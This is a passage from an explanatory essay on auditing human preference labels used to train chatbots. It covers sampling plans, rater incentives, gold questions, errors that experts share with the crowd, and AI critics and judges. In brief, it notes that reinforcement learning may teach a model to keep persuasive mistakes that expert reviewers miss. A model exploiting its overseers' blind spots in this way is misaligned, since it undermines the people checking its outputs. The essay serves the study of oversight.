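Manufacturers have long used this method, called acceptance sampling, to inspect deliveries, and Klie and colleagues propose it for labelled data. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the risk of a wrong decision in each direction. These choices determine how many labels to inspect and how many errors to tolerate. The 91-label test is one such plan. Reducing its risk of accepting a batch with 25% errors from 20% to 5% would raise the number of labels to about 169.

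That is still fewer than the 246 reviews needed to estimate the rate to within five points, because deciding whether a batch is good enough is easier than measuring how good it is. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can cut the number of inspections by up to half for comparable guarantees. Some plans reduce the number further by splitting the sample in two. The expert inspects the second part only if the first contains neither very few errors nor very many. The developer learns whether the batch passed but gets only a rough idea of its error rate.

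A schedule of batches still isn't enough when the developer knows that something has changed. A new model may write responses with subtler mistakes, new guidelines may confuse experienced raters, and new recruits may not have learned the guidelines yet. In each case the error rate can rise suddenly. Suppose it rises from 15% to 25% halfway through a batch. About half of the 91 sampled labels then come from before the change, so the average error rate in the sample is only 20%, and the chance of an alarm falls from about 80% to about 37%.

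The remedy is to start a new batch when the change happens and audit it separately. Auditing the first few hundred labels early would also limit the work lost to a misunderstanding. When the cause of a rise is unclear, it helps to have raters periodically judge a fixed set of comparisons, as OpenAI has done, because the responses in that set stay the same.

### Deterring careless work

A rater who knows that an expert may check a label has a reason to take care over it. How often the expert has to check depends on what the rater gains by rushing and stands to lose. Let $g$ be the value of the time a shortcut saves on one label, $L$ the penalty when an audit goes against the rater, and $a$ the chance of an audit. Let $d$ be the chance that the audit catches the shortcut, meaning how much more often the expert overrules a rushed label than a careful one. Rushing stops paying when the expected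 penalty $adL$ is at least $g$, so the minimum audit probability is

$$a = \frac{g}{d\,L}$$

Suppose a rater earns $1.50 for a label that takes six minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. Clicking at random after one minute saves five minutes, worth $1.25. A careful rater is wrong 25% of the time and a random click 50% of the time, so $d$ is 25%. If the penalty is losing a $50 bonus, the expert has to check 10% of the labels. If the penalty is losing work worth $500, checking 1% is enough.

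Developers thus need very few checks if penalties are heavy, but they can rarely impose such penalties. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, note that in most real applications a worker's pay can't go below zero. If a rater can lose at most the $1.50 paid for the label, the formula gives an audit probability of 333%, which means rushing would still be profitable even if developers checked every label.

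Penalising single labels would also be unfair. A careful rater who completes 1,000 labels under the 10% scheme would have about 100 checked and 25 overruled, and would lose $1,250 of the $1,500 earned. A developer therefore has to judge raters on their records over many audits, which takes more reviews.

Shortcuts that usually give the right label are the hardest to deter. If the longer response is better 70% of the time, a rater who always picks it is wrong 30% of the time, only five percentage points more often than a careful rater. With the $50 penalty, the expert would have to check half of all labels to make this shortcut unprofitable. Yet this is the kind of habit that produces systematic error.

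Audit penalties don't deter honest mistakes. If a rater reads both ibuprofen responses carefully and wrongly believes the long one, the rater has saved no time, so there is no gain for a penalty to outweigh. The threat of an audit can make raters put in more effort, but a rater who knows nothing about drug interactions will choose the same response after ten minutes as after five.

### Spot checks or agreement with other raters

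Since expert reviews are expensive, economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to motivate raters without them. In peer prediction, a rater earns more when their answers match other raters' answers in a way that careful work would produce. If everyone else judges carefully, a rater can match them best by judging carefully too.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) identified the weakness in this scheme in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their running example was students grading one another's essays. If the students all grade by something they can see at a glance, such as length or formatting, they agree with one another and collect the reward without reading the essays. When payment depends only on the grades, there is no general way to determine which feature the students are agreeing about.

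They then compared two ways of using a limited number of trusted evaluations. In the simple scheme, a teaching assistant checks some essays. The student's reward depends on matching the assistant on those essays and is fixed on the rest. The minimum checking rate has the same form as the formula above, with the cost of effort divided by the extra reward that effort earns in a check. The combined scheme replaces the fixed reward on unchecked essays with peer prediction.

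Gao and colleagues proved that the combined scheme needs at least as many checks as a fixed reward, even though it uses more information, if honest work is to be the best outcome for the whole group. Their proof covers every peer-prediction rule of the general type that they knew of. When all the other students are grading by length, a student who starts reading properly loses the reward for agreeing with them, so the checks have to make up for that loss as well as for the effort. With a fixed reward, the checks only have to make up for the effort, because what the other students do makes no difference.

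Xu and colleagues dispute how widely this result applies. They describe earlier simulations in which peer prediction motivated workers about as well as checking 20% of tasks against the truth, provided the workers were already making a fairly high effort. The results differ partly because Gao and colleagues wanted to minimise the number of checks and treated the rewards as free, which suits grades and badges, whereas Xu and colleagues measured how much money it takes to get a given level of effort. Their model also lets workers vary their effort gradually, while the students either read the essay or don't.

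For preference labels, the most important assumption is probably that workers honestly report whatever impression their effort gave them. Xu and colleagues make this assumption, which excludes workers who agree to judge by length. Raters of chatbot responses can all see which response is longer, so they can end up judging by length even without conspiring. Paying them to agree would reward the habits that a spot-audit is supposed to find. Peer prediction looks more suitable for tasks where raters have no such easily seen feature to agree on.

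### Judging individual raters

An audit large enough to judge the whole workforce can be far too small to judge any one rater. If careful raters agree with the expert 75% of the time, a rater who clicks at random on a fifth of the comparisons and judges the rest carefully will agree 70% of the time. Telling 70% from 75% with the same error risks as in the drift test takes about 480 reviews of that rater's labels. For 50 raters, the total would be about 24,000.

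Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion from real preference data. They calculated the smallest possible error in telling careless raters from fully committed ones, using an ideal test that knew how the whole population would vote on each pair. On three datasets, this test needed 100 to 500 reviewed labels per rater, because most pairs were close calls that careful and careless raters label similarly. A fourth dataset, with clearer differences between responses, needed far fewer. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check of 100 to 500 would cover a tenth to a half of the output, leaving little reason not to have the experts do the labelling themselves.

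Gold questions reduce the cost, because an expert can answer each one once and the developer can then put it to hundreds of raters. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, asked how many are enough when each worker answers a limited number of questions. More gold questions give a better measure of the worker but leave fewer answers on the questions that matter. In their simplest model, each worker has a personal bias, and the developer estimates it from $k$ gold questions and subtracts it from the worker's other answers. If a worker answers $\ell$ questions in total, the average squared error is proportional to

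$$\frac{1}{\ell-k}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

and is smallest when $k$ is close to the square root of $\ell$. A worker who answers 100 questions should get about ten gold ones, and a worker who answers 1,000 about 32.

A statistical model that also uses comparisons between workers' other answers can work with fewer gold questions, sometimes just one per worker. But in a simulation where workers were biased and the model was built for unbiased workers, it needed almost half of all questions to be gold and still did worse than the simpler method.

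The researchers tested the rule on 155 students guessing the prices of household goods and 386 people predicting the margins of American football games. The rule fitted the football data well but suggested somewhat too few gold questions for the prices. Every student tended to guess prices too low, and comparing their guesses could not have revealed this systematic error without a known price.

The square-root rule is only a rough guide for preference labels, because it is meant for combining numerical guesses, and a choice between two responses carries much less information than a price. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) suggest using a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred, to decide which preference raters earn a bonus (*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*). In their theory, extra questions help less than one would expect because, as the test becomes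 more accurate, a calculating rater can ease off until they only just clear the pass mark. Some luck therefore always remains in who passes. By their formula, going from 25 questions to 100 reduces this luck by a factor of only about 2.4.

They also recommend questions that have a clear answer and look like ordinary work. In an experiment with 90 online raters, they compared these with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Results on the realistic questions were a better indicator of a rater's accuracy on the remaining comparisons. But small pools of gold questions become less effective with reuse. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers can recognise and flag questions that keep coming back.

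Liu and colleagues chose their clear-cut questions by selecting the comparisons for which a reward model had the highest confidence. On most of the six datasets, the model matched the human label in more than 90% of these comparisons. But a reward model that has learned the crowd's mistakes may have equally high confidence in those mistakes. The researchers suggest having experts filter the final set, which seems essential for questions of fact.

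### Looking at the results early

The calculations so far assume that the developer sets the sample size in advance and draws conclusions only when the expert has finished. In practice, people look sooner. Suppose the developer recalculates an ordinary 95% interval every evening and plans to stop once the error rate looks acceptable. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, but the chance that at least one misses grows with each look. It is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks and about 25% with 20.

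A confidence sequence lets the developer check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. It is a series of intervals, one after each review, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true rate.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine two gamblers for each possible error rate, one betting that the true rate is higher and the other that it is lower. Each starts with $1. If the true rate is 15%, bets against 15% are fair, so each of the two gamblers making them has at most a 1-in-40 chance of ever reaching $40. The interval consists of all the rates against which neither gambler has reached $40. The chance of excluding the true rate at any point in the audit is therefore at most 2 in 40, or 5%.

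Audits of this kind needed many expert reviews until *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ATLAS, a method that needs fewer. ATLAS sorts labels into groups, uses the reviews so far to predict how many labels in each group the expert would change, and selects more labels for review from large groups where the outcome is uncertain. It then weights each result according to that label's chance of being selected, so the estimate stays unbiased even when the predictions are poor. The table gives the median number of reviews needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence.

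| Dataset | ATLAS | ATLAS with random selection | Older confidence sequence | Sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 603 | 814 | 4,021 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10N (photographs) | 790 | 980 | 4,035 | 1,434 |
| ReImageNet (photographs) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 281 | 293 | 435 | 119 |

The wildlife set has 33,403 labels, and the errors cluster at particular camera stations, so an auditor can learn a lot about a station's records by reviewing a few of them. On this set, ATLAS needed fewer reviews than even a fixed-size sample. On the last two datasets, it needed roughly twice as many as a fixed-size sample because it allows the auditor to stop at any time. The fixed-size figures are somewhat optimistic, since they use the true variability of the errors, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance.

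"Task-aware" means that the method also favours labels whose correction would most change the figure the developer cares about. In the Kenyan project, that figure was a diversity score used to pay for conservation. The score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts corrected them. Mistaking a cow for a lion inflates the score far more than confusing two common antelopes. On more complicated scores like this one, ATLAS needed 36% to 71% fewer reviews than random selection. An auditor of preference labels could similarly give more weight to a wrong label about a drug than to one about a router.

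### Catching most of the errors

Every audit described so far leaves nearly all the wrong labels in place. A developer who wants to correct most of them must have far more labels reviewed. With random selection, an expert who reviews 2% of the labels finds about 2% of the errors, so correcting at least 90% of the errors means reviewing 90% of the labels.

In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (October 2026), Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues use a confidence score to reduce this number. An expert reviews every decision whose score falls below a threshold and spot-checks a small random share of the others. The threshold rises when a spot-check finds an error above it and gradually falls when the expert finds errors below it. In the long run, the share of errors that escape review settles at the level the developer chose. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor,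 but the expert then has to review more decisions.

The researchers tested several versions of the method on AI decisions. Two test sets, with 7,040 and 1,361 items, involved screening for harmful chatbot responses. An AI model judged each response eight times, and the share of "safe" votes was the confidence score. On the larger set, this score averaged 0.83 for responses that people considered safe and 0.05 for unsafe ones. Other tests used two sets of political texts, two sets of photographs, and notes on interview transcripts, for which a stronger AI model took the expert's place. The share of missed errors stayed close to the target in most tests and slightly exceeded it in a few. These versions needed substantially less review than random auditing, and on the text and photograph labels the best version often came close to the best possible threshold in hindsight.

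Neither of the two October papers tests preference labels. Both assume the expert is always right, and Lin and colleagues do not address error patterns that change over time, which they leave to future work.

The obvious confidence score for a preference label is how strongly the raters agreed, but a mistake that every rater shares would then get the highest possible score. According to the theory of Gibbs and colleagues, if some errors have the top confidence score and the labels may arrive in the least favourable order, no method can guarantee to save more work than random auditing. With a steadier mix of labels the method can still save work, but rater agreement helps less as the number of shared errors grows.

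### What the same money buys

Published research contains little about what expert reviews of preference labels cost. Xu and colleagues note only that hiring an expert may cost much more than hiring several crowd workers. The figures in this example are therefore assumptions. Suppose a crowd label costs $1.50, as before, and a pharmacist paid $90 an hour takes the same six minutes. One expert review then costs $9, as much as six crowd labels.

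At $9 each, 91 reviews cost $819, 246 cost $2,214 and 1,537 cost $13,833. These are small sums for a large developer. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Meta spent more than $25 million on preference data for its 2023 model Llama 2, about 1,800 times the cost of the largest of these audits.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons with one crowd label each and $1,800 to spend on improving the labels. As in the earlier example, all raters get the same tenth of the comparisons wrong, and on the rest each rater errs independently 25% of the time. About 3,250 labels are wrong. The pharmacist is right 90% of the time on every kind of comparison.

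The $1,800 could buy 1,200 more crowd labels, enough to give 600 comparisons a majority vote of three, which would remove about 51 errors. It could instead buy 200 expert reviews, which would remove about 45 errors if the pharmacist's choices replaced the crowd's. Extra crowd labels are slightly better value for correcting labels, but either purchase would fix less than 2% of the errors.

The expert reviews are useful mainly because they reveal errors that the whole crowd makes. About 20 of the 200 comparisons mislead every crowd worker, and the pharmacist gets about 18 of them right. The 1,200 crowd labels would reveal none of these errors. If the developer uses those 18 cases to revise the guidelines so that half of such comparisons no longer mislead every crowd worker, the next 10,000 labels will contain about 375 fewer errors.

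To recognise the shared mistakes, though, the developer needs more than one crowd label on each audited comparison. Two extra crowd labels and an expert review cost $12 per comparison, so the same $1,800 covers 150 comparisons. The pharmacist would then overrule a unanimous crowd about 21 times, compared with about eight if the crowd shared no mistakes. Most of those eight would be the pharmacist's own errors.

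## Errors that experts make and share

Experts often disagree when they label the same comparison. The best evidence comes from MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowd raters and two screened subject experts labelled each comparison. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time.

That figure is less bad than it looks because the judges could also call a tie. With three possible labels, two people choosing evenly at random would disagree on two-thirds of the comparisons. The experts disagreed less often than that, but a developer who hired one of them as an auditor would often have got a different verdict by hiring the other.

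Ties also complicate any comparison between experts and the crowd, because the analyst has to decide what a pair's verdict is when its two judges split. Experts and crowd name opposite winners on 2.5% of comparisons if every split counts as a tie, but on 29.8% if a split goes to response A whenever either judge chose it. Jha avoided the problem by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd raters. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these. The two groups named opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

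Jha found much the same in MT-Bench, an older dataset labelled by two groups of experts, the researchers who built it and specialists they recruited. On 246 comparisons where each group was internally unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Either group could plausibly serve as expert auditors, but they would have overruled different sets of crowd labels.

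None of these figures shows who was right. They also come from one independent researcher, Jha, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis, though both datasets are public. In its favour, Jha fixed the decision rules in advance and reported both a failed run and a theory that the data contradicted.

How much experts disagree depends heavily on the question. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians judged whether a chatbot had given in to the patient in 95 simulated emergency consultations. Their agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians applied a single criterion to 50 items and reached only 0.47. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight qualities. The psychiatrists'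 reliability, on a related scale, was between 0.09 and 0.30, and they differed most on suicide and self-harm.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural background. Calling all of these differences errors would be misleading. The scores may also exaggerate how often the psychiatrists would disagree about which of two responses is better, since a psychiatrist's general habit of scoring low cancels out when they compare the two.

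### Why short rankings can stay the same

Despite the disagreements, expert and crowd labels ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order, as they did the six models in MT-Bench. Models are ranked by average win rate, and reversed labels largely cancel out in an average if they help each model about as often as they hurt it. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the win rates in MultiPref by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, and most neighbouring models were at least 2.5 points apart.

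A longer ranking fits more models into the same range, so a smaller shift can swap two of them. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model changes place in a ranking of ten evenly spaced models, and that a change is almost certain with twenty.

These probabilities are rough. Jha supports them by noting that the same method gives a 28% chance that a ranking of six models will change, which matches the result of resampling the real data. But the method assumes gaps of four points, and one real pair was only 0.8 points apart. Jha gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping, and a ranking is at least as likely to change as any one of its pairs, so the match at 28% looks like a coincidence. The general point still holds because closer models are easier to reorder.

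A stable ranking also gives little reassurance to a developer training a reward model. Training uses each label separately, so a wrong label about ibuprofen still harms the model even if an opposite mistake elsewhere cancels it out in the average.

### What an audit measures when the expert errs

An audit records how often the expert and the crowd disagree, which is not the same as how often the crowd is wrong. With only two possible labels, a disagreement means that exactly one side is wrong. Let $c$ be the crowd's error rate, $x$ the expert's, and $b$ the share of comparisons on which both are wrong. The crowd alone is wrong on $c-b$ of the comparisons and the expert alone on $x-b$, so the disagreement rate is

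$$D = (c-b)+(x-b) = c + x - 2b$$

Suppose the crowd is wrong on 25% of comparisons and the pharmacist on 10%. The audit's results can then vary widely, depending on how much their errors overlap.

| Overlap between errors | Both wrong | Disagreement the audit reports | Overruled labels that really were wrong | Crowd errors the expert misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35% | 71% | 0% |
| Independent errors | 2.5% | 30% | 75% | 10% |
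| Every expert error is also a crowd error | 10% | 15% | 100% | 40% |

The true crowd error is 25% in every row. In the last row, the audit misses 40% of the crowd's errors, all in comparisons where the pharmacist agreed with the crowd, which nobody has a reason to recheck. Yet this row would probably reassure a developer the most, because the disagreement rate is low and a second check would confirm every correction the pharmacist made.

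The formula doesn't work if judges can call a tie, because two judges can then give different labels and both be wrong.

A developer can correct the result if the expert's own error rates are known. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the correction for people who check a model's answers, and it applies equally to experts who check crowd labels. Let $s$ be the chance that the expert accepts a correct label, $\alpha$ the chance that the expert accepts a wrong one, and $r$ the share of labels the expert accepted. The true share of correct labels is

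$$\theta = \frac{r-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

If the pharmacist's errors are independent of the crowd's, the pharmacist accepts 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones, or 70% overall. The formula gives (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 75%, which is the crowd's true accuracy. If every pharmacist error is also a crowd error, the pharmacist accepts all the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones, or 85% overall. The formula then gives (85 − 10)/(90 − 10), or about 94%, which is too high.

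Knowing the pharmacist's 10% error rate is not enough to correct the audit. In the second case, a developer who assumed independent errors would calculate that the crowd was right on (85 − 10)/(90 − 10), or about 94%, of comparisons and wrong on only 6%. The uncorrected estimate was 15%, so the correction would have moved it further from the true 25%.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses several imperfect measurements in place of trusted labels. Such methods generally have to assume something about how the errors in different measurements are related, because agreement alone doesn't show whether two judges are both right or both wrong.

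### Where shared mistakes come from

Two experts can make the same mistake even if they pay attention to different things. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) built a mathematical model of the correlation between judges using five factors. One of the most important was the correlation between cues, the features judges base their decisions on. Suppose one pharmacist judges responses by the number of precautions and another by the technical vocabulary. If polished responses tend to have plenty of both, the two pharmacists will usually agree, and they may both overrate a polished response that is wrong about a drug.

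Experts with the same training may also have learned the same outdated advice. Guidelines can mislead both experts and the crowd. If they reward completeness but don't cover dangerous advice, anyone who follows them closely will favour the long ibuprofen response. The researcher who wrote the guidelines may be the least likely to notice the flaw. Time pressure makes an expert's methods more like the crowd's, since a pharmacist with one minute per comparison may go by a general impression instead of looking up the drug interaction.

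Discussing comparisons before judging them makes experts agree more, whether or not it makes them more accurate. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, agreement between researchers rose from 73% to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. Some of that increase probably came from correcting mistakes, but agreement after discussion isn't evidence that each expert reached the answer independently.

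Reinforcement learning may favour mistakes that are hard to spot. Obvious mistakes tend to score badly, so the ones that remain should be disproportionately persuasive. If a developer also trains on the experts' corrections, the model may learn to avoid the mistakes that experts notice and keep making the ones they miss.

Experts who use the same AI tool can pick up its errors too. The best evidence comes from ordinary online raters rather than experts. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. On questions an AI model had got wrong, the majority answer of three unaided raters was right 36.7% of the time. When the raters saw three candidate answers from an AI assistant, this fell to 20.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because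 the assistance helped on questions the model had got right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that raters were correcting fewer of the model's errors.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a milder pattern, in which the AI's answers did no measurable harm but gave little help when the AI was wrong, which is when people needed it most. On questions where the AI had low confidence, seeing its two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance.

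Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ten versions of a Google DeepMind fact-checking assistant. Raters relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and quotations. This suggests that an expert auditor can reasonably use AI to find a source, but should not ask it which response is better. However, the search results stopped helping as raters gained practice.

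### Why similar experts add little

Using the majority verdict of three pharmacists instead of one pharmacist's verdict reduces expert error, but less so when the pharmacists make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of comparisons and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. If half of each pharmacist's errors come from comparisons that fool all three, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on 5.8%. As with crowd raters, adding more pharmacists who make the same mistakes can't remove the 5% error they share.

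The formula that reduced 1,000 raters to 48 in the example about strain also expresses this loss. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

A correlation of 0 between judges' errors means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means the judges always fail together. If the correlation is $\rho$, the effective number of independent judges can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many judges a developer adds.

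| Number of experts | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The three pharmacists in the example have a correlation of about 0.47, so they measure the group's average error rate about as precisely as one and a half independent pharmacists would. That figure doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. An average correlation can also hide a close pair and an outsider. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, for example, the author and one of the two clinicians gave the same label on 47 of 50 items, so a majority vote of the three nearly always matched the label those two gave.

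Nobody seems to have published the correlation between expert auditors of preference labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates the correlation between ordinary people, using three datasets in which 100 people answered each question about how sentences relate. Ten human answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2.

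These figures probably overstate how independent people are. Kohli treated the majority of the 100 answers as correct and drew the ten human answers from the same 100. A mistake that most people shared would count as the right answer, and the few who avoided it would be marked wrong. Such shared mistakes are the main reason for hiring experts.

### Adjudicating part of the audit

If ordinary expert reviews are unreliable, a developer can have more senior experts adjudicate some of them. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) gives a method for combining three layers of labels: a cheap label on every item, fallible human labels on an audit sample, and adjudicated labels on a smaller part of that sample.

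In its simplest form, the method applies the difference correction twice. In the earlier example, the first correction lowered the estimate of how often the longer response was better from 64% to 52%. Suppose this correction used pharmacists' reviews of 1,000 random comparisons, and a panel of senior pharmacists then adjudicates a random 250 of them. If the panel chooses the longer response three percentage points less often than the first pharmacists did on those 250, the second correction lowers the estimate to 49%.

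The full method replaces the raw labels with predictions. For each comparison it calculates

$$\tilde{y} = g + \frac{R}{\pi}(m-g) + \frac{RV}{\pi q}(A-m)$$

and averages the results. Here $g$ predicts the panel's verdict from what is known about every comparison, $m$ predicts it using the pharmacists' labels as well, and $A$ is the verdict itself. $R$ is 1 if a pharmacist reviewed the comparison and 0 if not, and $V$ is 1 if the panel adjudicated it. The probabilities of selection for review and then for adjudication are $\pi$ and $q$. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it in large samples, as long as the developer knows both probabilities.

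The panel can look more often at comparisons on which two pharmacists disagreed, since it can contribute most there. But the developer also has to send it some on which they agreed. Chew and Williams insist on this because a developer who follows a rule of "adjudicate disagreements only" learns nothing about errors in the cases that look easy.

Chew and Williams also tested the method on a different kind of question, using it to estimate how strongly a label depends on some feature of the item. In simulations with 50,000 items, its typical error was 17% lower than with the adjudicated labels alone when the other labels were good, 10% lower when they were moderately noisy, and only about 1% lower when they were poor and there was little adjudication. On real Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had checked for personal attacks, the error was 15% lower. Treating the majority of two fallible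 human labels as the truth gave 95% intervals that never contained the right answer in any simulated scenario.

The gains are useful but modest, and they come from simulated audits of about 5,000 items, with up to 1,250 adjudicated. A developer who can afford only 200 expert reviews may not have enough adjudicated labels to fit the predictions well.

The method also assumes that the adjudicators are right, which can't be checked because the data contain no better label. Chew and Williams simulated adjudicators who were wrong on 5% of items on average, and more often on items with a high value of the feature under study. Intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time. Intervals based on the adjudicated labels alone did so 79% of the time. If the senior pharmacists all learned the same outdated advice, both corrections will move the estimate towards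 it.

### Experts with different blind spots

A second expert helps most when they are likely to make different mistakes from the first. For the ibuprofen comparison, a kidney doctor who has treated the consequences of the interaction might add more than another pharmacist who took the same course as the first. The doctor only needs to spot some of the pharmacist's mistakes, not be more accurate overall.

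In an experiment with AI judges, adding variety made the majority vote more accurate, but a small group of more accurate judges did better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better response in 400 pairs with known answers. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges, and their majority vote was 90.0% accurate. Adding five much weaker models raised these figures to 3.83 and 91.5%. Three of the leading models alone reached 93.3%.

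The psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues studied had similar training but still disagreed about what a good response should do. Human experts from different professions may differ even more in their standards, which is another drawback of variety. The developer will need the experts' written reasons to tell whether they disagree about a fact or about a goal.

A much less expensive safeguard is for each expert to label the comparison alone and record the label before any discussion or AI advice. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making people decide before they saw an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. A developer can then compare the experts' first labels and see how often discussion changed them. This won't remove errors the experts learned years ago, but it stops the audit procedure from adding new ones.

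Comparisons with checkable answers can expose an error that every expert shares. The developer might take a correct answer about a drug, insert a dangerous mistake into a copy that a reference book plainly contradicts, and include the pair in the experts' work without telling them. The developer can use these gold questions to measure $\alpha$, the term in the correction formula for the chance that an expert accepts a wrong label.

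Suppose the pharmacists accept the wrong label on 40 of 100 pairs with planted mistakes. Their true rate of missing such mistakes is then probably between 30% and 50%. If they also accept 85% of the crowd's labels and never reject a correct one, the formula puts the crowd's error rate between about 21% and 30%. That range is wide, but it accounts for mistakes the pharmacists miss, which the plain audit's 15% does not. The estimate assumes that the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones.

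*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes large-scale experiments at OpenAI in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and recorded what they had done. Other contractors then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, yet they caught substantially fewer of the bugs than AI models did. McAleese and colleagues noted that some reviewers lacked knowledge of particular software libraries, and that the planted bugs were quite different from the mistakes models make naturally.

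Developers can test experts by planting a response with a wrong drug dose, because the right dose can be looked up. Many questions have no such answer, and a developer can't plant a response that every psychiatrist would agree is slightly too directive. Good results on checkable comparisons are therefore weak evidence that an expert judges tone or emphasis well.

### AI critics and AI judges

An AI critic describes possible problems in a response, and a person then decides whether they are real. McAleese and colleagues tested their critic, a version of GPT-4, on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the response alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave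 a "flawless" response a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

The result showed that a second human reading could miss serious problems, but the critic didn't necessarily make reviewers four times as good at finding them. The 24% applies only to responses the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a check without that selection, so part of the gap comes from which responses people looked at. Reviewers who saw a critique may also have trusted it too much. The critic sometimes invented bugs, and McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. Today's models are far more capable, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

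An AI judge goes further and chooses the better response itself. Research from 2026 suggests that replacing the expert auditor with several AI judges from different companies adds less independence than it seems to. Kohli found that nine models from seven developers were worth about 2.2 independent judges on questions about how sentences relate. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On preference pairs, the equivalent was 2.0 independent judges.

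Most of the models Kohli studied are out of date, but Hossain and colleagues found an even stronger correlation between the errors of newer ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the preference pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

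A model with a different design may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When Jev, one of the decision models, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

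All these studies count an AI judge as wrong when it contradicts a human reference label, but some of those labels may themselves be wrong. When the judges are very accurate, a few wrong labels make a large difference to the measured correlation between their errors. Suppose 3% of the reference labels are wrong and each judge errs independently on 5% of the comparisons. The judges will usually all be right on that 3%, but they will all be counted as wrong, and the measured correlation will be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues showed that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation between ten less accurate models. But those models make many more errors of their own, so the test is weaker evidence about the leading ones.

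Some of the errors that AI judges appear to share could therefore be mistakes in the human labels. Bad labels would have to be fairly common to fully explain a correlation of 0.56, so the models probably do share real mistakes. In a spot-audit, it makes sense to have an expert examine the comparisons where accurate AI judges unanimously contradict the human label, without assuming that either side is right.

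AI judges may also agree with the crowd too often to audit it well. Jha tested three smaller models on MultiPref, and all of them agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Such an auditor would overrule fewer of the crowd's labels than the experts would. The models were also unreliable, reversing their preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the two responses. Jha couldn't explain why the models leaned toward the crowd, and larger models may not.

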